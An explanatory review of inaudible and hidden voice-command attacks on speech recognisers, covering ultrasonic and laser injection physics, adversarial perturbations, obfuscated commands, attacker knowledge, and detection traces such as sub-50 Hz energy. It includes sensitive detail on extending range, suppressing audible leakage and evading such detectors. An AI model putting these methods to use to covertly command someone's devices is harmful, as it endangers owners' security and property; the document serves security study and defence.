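# Inaudible and hidden voice commands: how speech recognisers of different architectures withstand them

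## How a voice-controlled device turns sound into action

A voice-controlled device is a phone, loudspeaker, car or other machine that records nearby speech, works out the words and acts on them. Its owner can ask it to place a call, send a message, buy something or open a door. But the request does not have to come from the owner. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes how a 2017 Burger King television advertisement containing the words "OK, Google" set off Google Home loudspeakers and Android phones in viewers' homes.

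Everyone in those living rooms could hear that command. Researchers have since built commands that people nearby either do not hear or do not recognise as speech. Whether such a command works depends partly on the hardware that records the sound and partly on the recogniser, the software that turns the recording into words, a command label or a response. Recognisers have different architectures, and an attack that works on one may fail on another.

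### From the microphone to the action

Suppose someone says a wake word, such as "Alexa", and then "lock the back door". *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides the device that picks this up into three parts: voice capture, speech recognition and command execution.

In the miniature microphones of phones and smart speakers, a thin membrane faces a fixed, perforated plate. Sound pressure bends the membrane, which changes the electrical capacitance between the two and produces a small alternating signal that follows the pressure of the voice. An amplifier strengthens this signal, and a low-pass filter then removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. Finally, a digitiser measures the signal at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second. Sampling at that rate can represent frequencies only up to about 22 kHz, half the sampling rate.

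An ultrasonic signal can get past the filter meant to block it, because the filter comes after the microphone and the amplifier. If either of them has already converted the signal to speech frequencies, the filter lets it through like any other speech.

Software then cleans up the recording. It may reduce noise, change the sampling rate and remove the stretches without speech (voice activity detection). Until it detects the wake word, the device runs only a small wake-word detector and takes no other commands. Zhang and colleagues describe two designs in use in 2017. Amazon's Echo accepted "Alexa" in any clear voice, while Apple's Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. That speaker check typically ran on the device and covered only the wake word. After activation, the recogniser, often on a company's server, took commands from any voice, so an attacker who got past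 the wake word faced no further check on the speaker.

The recogniser receives the recording condensed into features and returns the text "lock the back door". A language-understanding stage must interpret this text before the device can act on it. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a workflow in which this stage tags the parts of speech and works out how the words relate to each other. The device then matches the result with one of the actions its maker has defined, and the lock turns. Everything before the recogniser's model, from the microphone's membrane to the features, is the front end.

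### Spectral features

Most recognisers work on frequency measurements computed from the samples. Software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. In Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*. A voice hardly changes in that time, so a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, gives a fair picture of how much energy the frame contains at each frequency, such as 200 Hz or 1,500 Hz.

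People tell low pitches apart more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. It converts a frequency f in hertz into

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700).

The first 1,000 Hz span 1,000 mels, whereas the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 700. A filter bank adds up the energy in overlapping bands spaced evenly in mels, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because perceived loudness also grows more slowly than physical intensity. Each frame is now a short list of numbers, its log-mel energies. Whisper uses 128 per frame.

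Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, need one more step. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the list of band energies as a sum of smooth waves running across the spectrum, and the software keeps only the coefficients that carry most of the information. Chen and colleagues explain that this step was used because older statistical models worked poorly with inputs that rise and fall together, as neighbouring bands do, and the transform removes most of that correlation. Neural networks handle correlated inputs well, and plain filter banks have largely replaced MFCCs.

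Both kinds of feature lose information. They keep the strength of each frequency but discard its phase (the wave's position in its cycle), to which human hearing is less sensitive. A common MFCC set-up reduces a second of speech from 16,000 samples to 3,900 numbers, 39 per frame. Very different recordings can therefore produce nearly the same features, and some of those recordings do not sound like speech to a person.

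Some newer networks also learn this stage from data instead of using a hand-designed spectrum. HuBERT, a speech network first trained without transcripts, takes raw samples from the digitiser. It passes them through seven convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the signal and output one vector every 20 milliseconds.

### The families of recogniser

The classical recogniser was the dominant design by the 1990s. It searches for the word sequence W that best accounts for the observed features O:

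Ŵ = the W that maximises P(O | W) · P(W).

An acoustic model gives the factor P(O | W), the probability of these features given those words. A pronunciation lexicon lists each word as a string of phones, the individual sounds of the language. A hidden Markov model represents each phone as a short chain of states and can stay in a state for few frames or many, so it can match both fast and slow speech. For each state, a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, gives the probability of the features in a frame. A language model, here a table of how often short word sequences occur, gives the factor P(W). A search procedure, the Viterbi decoder, then finds the path with the best combined score. Stanford University's lecture slides, *Speech Recognition Introduction*, show the same parts in the same order. No single training run covers the whole system from MFCCs to words. Developers estimate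 the acoustic model from transcribed speech and the language model from text, and they take the lexicon from another source.

A hybrid recogniser replaces only the Gaussian mixtures, using a neural network that reads the features of a frame and outputs a probability for every state of the hidden Markov model. The lexicon, language model and search turn these probabilities into words as before. To train the network, developers need each frame of the training speech labelled with its state. They traditionally take those labels from a trained classical recogniser, a procedure that *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes as one of several separate stages. Training adjusts the network's parameters together but does not include the language model.

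End-to-end recognisers replace the chain with a single model. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) defines them as integrated models that can be trained jointly to minimise wrong words, without separately obtained sources of knowledge. They take in features or raw samples and output letters or word pieces. Alignment is difficult because a second of speech holds a hundred frames but only a dozen or so letters, and the transcript does not show which frames belong to which letter. The main designs differ in how they handle alignment.

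In CTC (connectionist temporal classification) the network outputs one symbol for every frame, either a letter or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The sequence d, i, i, blank, n, n, blank, n, e, r becomes "dinner", and the blank between the n's is what preserves the double letter. Since many frame sequences A collapse to the same transcript C, its probability given the audio X is a sum over all of them:

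P(C | X) = Σ over A of P(a₁ | h₁) · P(a₂ | h₂) · … · P(aₜ | hₜ),

where a₁ to aₜ are the symbols and h₁ to hₜ are the vectors that the encoder, the main body of the network, produces for the frames. In this product no symbol depends on any other once the audio is given. A CTC network consequently learns no language model of its own, and developers usually bring in a separate one during the search for the best transcript. In this respect it is not far from the hybrid design, and *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) likens its architecture to that of the hybrid's network. "Trained together" also needs a qualification here. Developers who turn HuBERT into a recogniser first train it on untranscribed speech, then freeze its convolutional layers and adjust the rest with CTC.

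An encoder-decoder has no output per frame. Its encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and its decoder writes the transcript one token (a letter or word piece) at a time. For each token the network computes attention weights, which fix how much each stretch of the recording counts towards the next choice. The probability of the transcript is

P(C | X) = P(c₁ | X) · P(c₂ | c₁, X) · P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, X) · …

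Each token depends on the ones before it, so the decoder is itself a language model, and it is trained jointly with the encoder. Whisper uses this design. It processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, as 3,000 frames that its convolutional layers reduce to 1,500 vectors. The standard form of the design must process the whole recording before it can output the first word.

A transducer avoids that wait and can output words while the speaker is still talking. Its encoder can run from left to right, as in CTC, while a prediction network takes in the letters output so far. A third, small network combines the outputs of these two into probabilities for the next symbol. All three are trained together. Google put a transducer on its Pixel 4 phone in 2019, as Prabhavalkar and colleagues report. The phone's recogniser also included an encoder-decoder that rescored the transducer's candidate transcripts,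 and a separate component that favoured likely phrases such as the names of contacts. A label like "transducer" may therefore not fully describe a commercial recogniser, which can combine two families.

The keyword spotter listens only for a wake word or a few fixed commands and never produces free text. Features of the sound go into a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each keyword and for "filler", meaning everything else. In an example from *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a network with four classes gives "left" a probability of 0.8 when somebody says that word. The device then applies a separate rule to the probabilities from successive stretches of sound to determine whether a keyword occurred. The simplest rule, according to *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025), is to pick the most probable class. An attacker can target only the labels that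 the network has, but these may include the one that wakes the device.

Audio-language models, which are large language models that take sound as input, are at the other end of the range. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey, describes their common design. An audio encoder, sometimes Whisper's, turns the waveform or its mel spectrogram into vectors, and another layer projects these into the space the language model uses to represent text. The model then processes speech and written instructions as one sequence, which it continues with text. That text may be a transcript, an answer or, if a developer has connected tools, a call to one of them. When the model calls a tool this way, there is no separate language-understanding stage.

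The parts of such a model usually come from different training runs. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), a typical example, keeps the speech encoder frozen, places an adapter of about 122 million parameters after it, and starts the language model from Qwen2.5, a family of text models.

Other designs turn the sound into discrete tokens first. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) outlines the usual procedure, which groups the encoder's vectors into clusters, gives each cluster a symbol, removes repetitions and adds the symbols to the model's vocabulary as if they were new words. This removes the need for an adapter, as the discrete model in *Beyond Transcription* (2026) illustrates. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that continuous vectors preserve more of the sound and so give it more ways to affect the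 meaning, while tokens discard fine detail but could be attacked directly. An attacker who can only play sound through a loudspeaker still has to find a sound that produces the tokens she wants.

### Three ways for a command to escape notice

An inaudible command travels on a signal outside human hearing, such as ultrasound or a modulated laser beam, which the microphone turns into speech. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes its ultrasonic version as an attack on the microphone itself, which ends up recording a normal voice command. Unlike hidden commands that work by fooling the recogniser, this attack doesn't require a transcription error. The recogniser is correct when it transcribes "unlock the back door", because those words are in the recording. The words may be unclear, however, so a recogniser that copes well with poor recordings may even be easier to command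 in this way.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an audible sound, computed against a particular model so that the model outputs something else. The attacker starts from a recording x, perhaps a song, and looks for an addition δ that makes the following sum small:

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖.

Here f is the recogniser and y is the text the attacker wants. The loss ℓ measures how far the recogniser's output is from y, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and c sets how heavily a large change is penalised. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to δ until the recogniser outputs y. People nearby hear the song, perhaps with a little noise in it, because the louder sound masks the addition. The fault lies in the recogniser, not the microphone. Since the attacker fitted δ to one set of parameters, it may not work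 on a recogniser with different ones.

Obfuscated commands are audible, but people hear them as noise while the recogniser interprets them as commands. They exploit the information lost when sound is reduced to features. An attacker can take the MFCCs of a spoken command and construct a waveform that has nearly the same MFCCs but that listeners cannot understand. Abdullah and colleagues class some such attacks as signal-processing attacks and judge them less dependent on the model than computed perturbations, because different recognisers extract similar features. Like perturbations, obfuscated commands act on the recogniser's software, and the microphone records them faithfully.

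### What the attacker knows and where she stands

A white-box attacker knows everything about the recogniser, including its parameters, as anyone can by downloading an open-source model. A black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Abdullah and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who knows only some of the components, and a no-box attacker, who cannot even send the recogniser a test recording. Someone trying to garble the automatic transcripts of a wiretap is a no-box attacker.

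Some services return only the transcript, while others return a probability for each candidate word, such as 90% for "lock" and 7% for "look". With probabilities, an attacker can see whether a small change to the audio has moved the score in the right direction. With only a transcript, she learns nothing until the word changes, so she needs more attempts, which can cost money and attract attention. Alternatively, she can compute the perturbation on a model she knows and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against a different model. Abdullah and colleagues found that computed perturbations almost never transferred between speech recognisers. Chen and colleagues disputed this a year later, reporting transfer from the open model DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial service.

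The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are not always applied consistently. Liu and colleagues list DolphinAttack, the ultrasonic attack of Zhang and colleagues, as white-box, while Abdullah and colleagues list it as black-box. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has bought and studied the same model of device but never touches the victim's. Both labels are defensible because the attacker knows the hardware well but need not know any of the recogniser's parameters, though neither is very informative for an attack on the microphone.

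Time also limits what an attacker can know. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have the whole utterance from those who have heard only its beginning. An attacker who plays her own doctored song can take as long as she likes to prepare it, but one who wants to disturb a live speaker must compute her noise before the next words arrive.

An attack is easiest when the attacker can give the recogniser a sound file directly inside the computer, because nothing degrades the sound. Many perturbations have worked only this way. An over-the-air attack must still work after the sound has been altered by a loudspeaker, echoes from the walls, background noise and the victim's microphone. A telephone line also compresses the sound and loses some of the data. Perturbations tend to need to be stronger to work under these conditions. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack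 on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear the over-the-air attacks published so far.

An inaudible command works only through a real microphone, and the attacker's equipment has to be within range of it. Song and Mittal reached an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres, while *MetaGuardian* (2025) cites laser attacks from more than 100 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who hides a small loudspeaker near the victim's desk or walks past carrying one. The owner may be in the room but is not looking at the device and does nothing to help the attacker.

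### Measures of success

An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, while a targeted attack has to produce words or an action chosen by the attacker. For targeted attacks on a sleeping device, researchers measure activation, the share of attempts in which the wake word takes effect, separately from recognition of the exact command. If a phone wakes up but misunderstands the command, the attempt counts only as an activation.

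Studies of recognisers often report the word error rate (WER) instead:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, since a recogniser can add any number of words. It also counts every word alike, which makes it a poor guide to danger. If a perturbation turns the owner's command "lock the back door" into "log a black store", all four words are wrong and the WER is 100%, but nothing happens. A perturbation that turns it into "unlock the back door" gets only one word in four wrong, a WER of 25%, yet it unlocks the door. For comparison, Jurafsky and Martin give 25.5% as a typical WER for dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones, with no attacker present, and 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks.

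A researcher can also count errors against the phrase the attacker wanted, so that a lower WER means a more successful attack. Requiring an exact match is stricter, and sometimes too strict, because a transcript such as "unlock back door" is missing a word but may still open the door. In trials on real devices, the simplest measure is whether the device carried out the action.

The other half of success is going unnoticed. For perturbations the usual figure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

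SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the original sound / energy of the perturbation).

At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the original's energy, and a higher figure means a weaker perturbation. Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio measures the change to the signal, not what people perceive. The same added energy can be inaudible during a drum passage but noticeable in a pause. The ratio has no clear meaning for an obfuscated command, which need not be based on a harmless original, and it is not relevant to ultrasound, which is inaudible because of its frequency.

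The remaining method is the listener test, in which researchers play the sound to people and ask what they notice. Noticing an odd sound and making out the words are separate results, so an obfuscated command can attract attention and still keep its words hidden. The choice of listeners matters even for commands that are supposed to be inaudible. *MetaGuardian* puts the usual range of such attacks at 16 to 40 kHz, but Zhang and colleagues stayed above 20 kHz because children can still hear sounds between 18 and 20 kHz.

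## Theory: why microphones pick up commands people cannot hear

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure on its membrane. Ultrasound would leave it as ultrasound, and the low-pass filter would then remove it. Real microphones only come close to this. If s is the incoming sound, engineers describe the output as a power series:

output = A·s + B·s² + C·s³ + …

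A is the ordinary gain, and B and C are much smaller. The first term dominates for sounds of normal strength, as Song and Mittal note, so the others make no practical difference when someone records a conversation. But with strong ultrasound, the squared term can produce speech that was not audible in the room.

### The square law

Multiplying two tones gives two new tones, one at the sum of their frequencies and one at the difference. Squaring a sound multiplies each of its tones by itself and by every other tone. In Song and Mittal's example, a microphone receives tones of 25 and 30 kHz, both inaudible. The squared term adds tones at 50, 55 and 60 kHz, which the filter removes, and one at 5 kHz, which it lets through.

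To transmit speech instead of a whistle, the attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. The strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, rises and falls with the waveform of the speech. In the simplest case the "speech" is a single audible tone:

s = (1 + m cos at) · cos bt

Here a is the frequency of the audible tone and b that of the carrier, each multiplied by 2π, and t is time. The modulation depth m is how strongly the carrier's amplitude varies. At m = 0 the amplitude is constant, and at m = 1 it drops to zero at the bottom of every cycle of the audible tone.

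This signal has no energy at the audible frequency. A 1 kHz tone on a 30 kHz carrier consists of three ultrasonic tones, at 29, 30 and 31 kHz. The outer two are the sidebands. Squaring gives

s² = (1 + m cos at)² · cos² bt.

Since cos² bt equals ½ + ½ cos 2bt, half of the result lies around twice the carrier frequency, where the filter removes it. The other half is

½(1 + m cos at)² = ½ + m cos at + ½m² cos² at.

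Applying the same identity to cos² at leaves

(½ + m²/4) + m cos at + (m²/4) cos 2at.

The first part is a constant. The second is the original tone, at its audible frequency and with amplitude m. The third is the second harmonic, a tone at twice that frequency with amplitude m²/4. In the 1 kHz example, the original tone comes from the 1 kHz gap between the carrier and each sideband, and the harmonic comes from the 2 kHz gap between the two sidebands.

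The harmonic's amplitude is m/4 times that of the tone. At full modulation depth (m = 1) this is a quarter, or 12 dB below the tone. Reducing the depth to m = ½ puts the harmonic 18 dB below the tone but also makes the tone 6 dB weaker, so the copy is cleaner but fainter. The microphone multiplies both amplitudes by the small factor B.

The cubic term adds nothing audible here, because the cube of a cosine contains only the carrier frequency and three times that frequency. The fourth-power term adds an audible component, but in most accounts it is too weak to matter.

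For a whole command, replace m cos at with the speech waveform v. What remains below the filter's limit is then

B · (½ + v + ½v²).

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) derive the same expression in *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense*. The microphone recovers the speech v, a process called demodulation, and adds a distortion, ½v². The algebra also holds when v is not speech. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) describes devices that send noise by the same route to make nearby recordings unusable.

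### Why the filter comes too late

The filter separates signals only by frequency, so it cannot remove the copy of a 1 kHz tone without also removing real sounds at 1 kHz. If the same filter came before the nonlinear part, it would remove the tones at 29, 30 and 31 kHz before they could be squared.

It is less clear which part is nonlinear. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) places the effect in the preamplifier. Roy and colleagues name both diaphragms and amplifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by recording the microphone's output voltage before it reached the separate preamplifier. They played a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier to a miniature (MEMS) microphone and to an electret microphone taken from a headphone, and a 2 kHz signal appeared in both outputs.

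The effect therefore doesn't require a separate preamplifier. The measurement doesn't show whether the membrane or the electronics in a MEMS microphone produce it, because the package also holds a chip that turns the changing capacitance into a voltage. The attack works wherever the effect arises among these parts, since they all come before the filter. But if the speech already exists at the microphone's output, a designer cannot rely on an extra filter between the microphone and the preamplifier.

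### Traces in the recording

The distortion ½v² contains the sum and the difference of every pair of frequencies in the speech, but the structure of the voice limits the damage to the command. A voiced sound consists of a fundamental, say 120 Hz, and its multiples at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on. Sums and differences of these frequencies are also multiples of 120 Hz. Much of the distortion therefore falls on frequencies where the voice already has energy, and the words stay intelligible.

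On real hardware, the harmonics can be far stronger than the square law predicts. Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet. At the lowest carrier frequencies they tried, the components at 800 and 1,200 Hz in the recording were stronger than the tone itself, and recognition of spoken commands failed. Under the square law, the 800 Hz component would be at least 12 dB weaker than the tone, and there would be no component at 1,200 Hz. The tablet must have had further nonlinearity, which Zhang and colleagues suspect came from its audio-processing circuits. The square law explains why the attack works, but it can't predict how clear a command will be on a particular device.

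Ultrasonic commands leave a second trace in the recording, at frequencies below the voice. Squaring a tone that swells and fades produces a slow rise and fall, because the square is never negative and its average grows with the tone's strength. Each loud syllable therefore adds a slow bump at a few tens of hertz or less. A person speaking to the device produces almost no energy below 50 Hz. Roy and colleagues found that energy in this band rose with the loudness of ultrasonic commands but stayed flat for legitimate speech.

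Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce sound below 50 Hz, so energy in that band is weak evidence of an attack. Roy and colleagues therefore also checked whether the energy rose and fell in time with the fundamental of the voice, which a fan's would not. In principle, an attacker could cancel the low-frequency energy by playing an inverted copy of it as audible-band sound, but ultrasound and low-frequency sound travel through the room to the microphone differently, and the attacker doesn't know either path precisely enough for the two to cancel. Adding random noise to the band would hide the timing but raise the energy, which is also suspicious.

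The same positive square makes the waveform lopsided. With the constant removed, a single tone at full depth and its harmonic together reach 1.25 in one direction and only 0.75 in the other. Real speech is more balanced, but Roy and colleagues found that this skew alone separated attacks from real speech only narrowly.

The last trace is a change in the relative strength of the frequencies. Each frequency of the speech travels as a pair of ultrasonic sidebands, and emitters and microphones respond very unevenly in that range, so one part of the voice may arrive strongly while another almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues compared an ultrasonic command with the original and with an ordinary recording of it, and found that it differed from both between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They used one carrier frequency, so the affected band may well be different on other equipment.

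### Range against audibility

Because the copy comes from the squared term, halving the amplitude of the ultrasound at the microphone cuts the copy's amplitude to a quarter, a loss of 12 dB instead of 6, so these experiments use powerful emitters. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 dB at 10 cm from theirs, close to the level at which audible sound becomes painful.

In open space, the amplitude of a sound halves each time the distance doubles. To keep the copy equally strong at twice the distance, an attacker must double the emitted amplitude, which takes four times the power. Range should therefore grow with the square root of power. Song and Mittal's measurements fit this well. When they raised the input power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, a factor of 2.6, their range to an Android phone grew from 222 to 354 cm, a factor of 1.6. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than speech, so the power needed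 should rise faster over longer distances.

The attacker's loudspeaker is also an obstacle, because its diaphragm and amplifier add a squared term to its output. When driven hard enough, the loudspeaker itself demodulates the command and emits audible speech into the room. This leaked speech, like the copy in the microphone, grows with the square of the emitted amplitude. Doubling that amplitude doubles the range but quadruples the amplitude of the leaked speech, an increase of 12 dB. Roy and colleagues confirmed that people could hear the leakage by having five volunteers rate its loudness at marked places in a building.

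Another, simpler leak occurs when the carrier is too close to 20 kHz, so that the lower sideband reaches into the range of hearing. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a sound like crickets. Raising the carrier frequency prevents this leak, but not the one caused by the emitter's squared term.

That leak depends on which frequencies pass through the same emitter. Roy and colleagues spread the command over an array of 61 small emitters, so that each handled only a narrow band of the speech. Frequencies within a narrow band differ little, so the leakage falls mostly below about 50 Hz, where human hearing is very insensitive. The microphone receives all the bands together and still forms the complete command. Without this division, the leakage was almost 5 dB above the threshold of hearing, but with it the leakage stayed below the threshold and the range reached about 25 feet (7.6 metres).

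Accounts differ on why the attack by Roy and colleagues reached no further than 7.6 metres. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the limit to the return of audible leakage, whereas Roy and colleagues attribute it to the power of their amplifier. Later work suggests that 7.6 metres was not a physical limit. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a 40-emitter system that reached 19.8 metres with one phone model but only 10 with another, and that needed bulky equipment and external power. The portable device built by Ning, He and colleagues reached 8.85 metres with a finely structured passive material in front of the emitter. The material blocks some of the audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound.

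These methods ease the trade-off between range and secrecy without removing it, and they do little to help commands pass through walls. Roy and colleagues' attack failed when doors and windows were closed. They suspected that more power might get through, but did not test this. They also left open whether ultrasound that strong would trigger nonlinearity in the human ear, which might let bystanders hear the command.

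### Near-ultrasound and solid surfaces

Ordinary loudspeakers can't produce most of the ultrasonic range. Audio equipment commonly handles 48,000 samples a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 24 kHz, and loudspeakers often weaken sounds above 20 kHz. Near-ultrasound is the band just below 20 kHz. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) asked whether an attacker could deliver an inaudible command over the internet. They used the band from 16 to 20 kHz, according to their project page.

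The microphone picks up the command through the same physics, but the sound can now come from the victim's own loudspeaker. A clip played on a phone can enter that phone's microphone or the microphone of another device nearby. The attacker needs someone to play the clip on a loudspeaker within range, but doesn't need to put any equipment in the room.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2017 that carriers just below 20 kHz would not work, because the filter lets them through along with the copy and they spoil the recording. The later attack shows that such carriers can sometimes work, but it is less reliably inaudible because children can hear sounds in that band.

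Ultrasound can also travel through a tabletop. An emitter pressed against the underside sends vibrations along the surface to a phone lying on top, and the phone's microphone demodulates the command as before. Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* describes a 2020 experiment with a metal table and 17 phone models. The emitter needs no line of sight to the phone, so it can stay hidden, but both must touch the table.

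Contact matters because most of a wave reflects when it meets a material of very different density and stiffness. Engineers call this difference an impedance mismatch. According to SciTechDaily, one of the researchers behind the experiment recommended increasing the mismatch by putting the phone on a tablecloth.

A solid surface also distorts the command because high frequencies travel faster than low ones in a plate, an effect called dispersion. In air, all frequencies travel at practically the same speed. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) approximates the speed in a plate as proportional to the square root of the frequency. The 31 kHz sideband in the earlier example would then travel about 3% faster than the 29 kHz one and get further ahead of it with distance.

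Researchers played "Hi Siri" into a table and recorded it on the surface and in the air above. The waveform had changed noticeably in both recordings, an effect they criticise earlier work for ignoring. But that earlier work did control phones through tables, so dispersion evidently does not destroy every command. It should matter more over longer distances.

### Light

An attacker can send a voice command by laser, varying the beam's brightness to follow the speech waveform. The brightness varies around a steady level because it cannot be negative. When the beam enters the small hole that admits sound to a MEMS microphone, the output voltage follows the brightness, so the attack needs neither an ultrasonic carrier nor a squared term.

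Sugawara and colleagues shone a laser beam whose intensity varied at 1 kHz into such a microphone and recorded a 1 kHz wave without noticeable distortion. Doubling the variation in intensity roughly doubled the output. The microphone responded across the whole audible range to both a blue and a red laser. Since the conversion is nearly linear, the recording should contain no ½v² term, and so none of the slow bumps and lopsided peaks that the square law produces. A detector that looks for those traces should therefore miss commands sent by light.

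A microphone responds to light through both its chip and its diaphragm. Sugawara and colleagues opened one and aimed a laser at its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip, where light frees electric charges and creates a current. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but light on the diaphragm still produced one. This second signal involves the photoacoustic effect, in which light causes vibration. Alexander Graham Bell discovered the effect in 1880.

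Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, separated three mechanisms by which laser light produces a signal in eight commercial microphones. The light can heat the diaphragm so that it bends. The warm diaphragm can also heat the air next to it, which expands and pushes on the diaphragm. The third mechanism is a current that light can create in the chip. The researchers distinguished the mechanisms by using several laser colours and a vacuum chamber, which was useful because the second mechanism depends on the surrounding air pressure.

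The diaphragm absorbs blue light well, and in seven of the eight microphones the response to blue light came mainly from heating of the air. Infrared light passes through the diaphragm more easily and reaches the chip, where in six of the eight it caused an electrical signal 2 to 100 times as strong as the photoacoustic signal from the heated air. A microphone that resists one colour may therefore still respond to another.

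The two heating mechanisms weaken high frequencies more than low ones, because the diaphragm has less time to warm up and cool down when the light's brightness varies faster. In the model of Cyr and colleagues, doubling the frequency of the sound weakens the signal by 6 to 9 dB, depending on the mechanism and the frequency. A command that enters this way should sound duller than the original, with its consonants weakened most.

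An attack using light needs a line of sight to the microphone's opening and a precisely aimed and focused beam. But light passes through closed windows, and raising its power causes no audible leakage. Sugawara and colleagues reached 110 metres, the longest distance safely available to them, and expected power, optics and aim to limit the range beyond that.

### Electromagnetic coupling

Some attacks bypass the microphone's membrane. A changing electromagnetic field induces a voltage in any conductor it crosses, and the electronics connected to that conductor cannot distinguish this voltage from one produced by sound. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Kasmi and colleagues, who injected voice commands into smartphones through headphone cables, which acted as antennas. The frequency of a radio wave is far above the audible range, so the signal must also pass through a nonlinear component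 to recover the speech. This attack requires a cable plugged into the phone.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe another version that uses the magnetic field of a wireless charger. Such a field weakens quickly with distance, and they put its reach at 5 cm, which is enough for a phone lying on the charger.

### What this means for the recogniser

The recogniser receives distorted but real speech by all these routes, so the attacker needs to know how the device's hardware responds but nothing about the model.

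Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the speech survives by comparing the MFCCs, the condensed spectral features described in the previous section, of the word "Hey". They measured the distance between two sets of MFCCs using mel-cepstral distortion, a score where 0 means identical and anything below 8 usually counts as acceptable for recognition. An ordinary recording of the word, played aloud, scored 3.1 against the original. The ultrasonic version scored 7.6, just inside the limit, but the test used only one word recorded on one phone.

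Roy and colleagues also ran their recordings through Sphinx, a classical open-source recogniser. It recognised words in the ultrasonic commands about as accurately as words in normal human speech. They concluded that speech quality did not limit the commands' range.

The audio hardware seems to matter more than the recogniser. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between iPhone models that all ran Siri, and similar results for two phones of the same model. The recogniser still has some influence. On a single iPhone, Siri and the voice search in Google's Chrome browser accepted ultrasonic commands from different distances. Sugawara and colleagues saw a larger gap on Facebook's Portal Mini, a smart speaker that supports two assistants. When they aimed a laser at the same microphone, commands that began with "Hey Portal" needed six times as much light as those that began with "Alexa".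 They attributed this gap to the assistants' different recognition software.

Changing a speech recogniser's architecture can make an inaudible command easier or harder to recognise, depending on how well the new model handles added harmonics, missing frequencies and noise.

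## Theory: what each kind of recogniser exposes to an attacker

Adversarial perturbations and obfuscated commands exploit how the software processes an accurate recording, so the recogniser's design affects them much more than it affects ultrasound or light attacks. Most recognisers start with similar feature extraction and differ in the later steps.

### Feature extraction

A classical recogniser may reduce each 25-millisecond frame of audio to 13 MFCCs. (Sets of 39 numbers per frame usually add the rates at which these 13 change, calculated from neighbouring frames.) The frames overlap, with 100 starting every second, so at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, each second's 16,000 samples become 1,300 coefficients. An attacker can therefore make small changes to those samples in at least 14,700 independent directions and leave the coefficients almost as they were.

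Filter banks discard less, but the 80 values per frame, or 8,000 a second, used in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) still leave at least half of the directions free. Networks that learn their features from raw samples need not lose any information at this stage, so the counting argument does not apply to them.

Obfuscated commands exploit the fact that many waveforms produce the same features. Chen and colleagues describe how an attacker can work backwards from a command's features to one of these waveforms. She needs to know how the recogniser extracts features, but not what its model does with them. Other early processing steps can also help her. Voice activity detection applies a threshold, from which she can learn how strong her sound must be, and some front ends boost high frequencies, including any that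 she has added.

To compute a perturbation, the attacker needs derivatives, which give the change in each feature when one sample changes slightly. She doesn't have to work backwards from the features to the audio. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, worked out these derivatives for a log-spectrum front end. Cutting out a frame multiplies its samples by fixed numbers, and the Fourier transform adds them up with fixed weights, so the derivatives of both steps are constant. The squared magnitude and the logarithm have standard derivatives. The researchers could therefore treat these steps as extra layers at the start of the neural network and trace an error in the output back to the individual samples.

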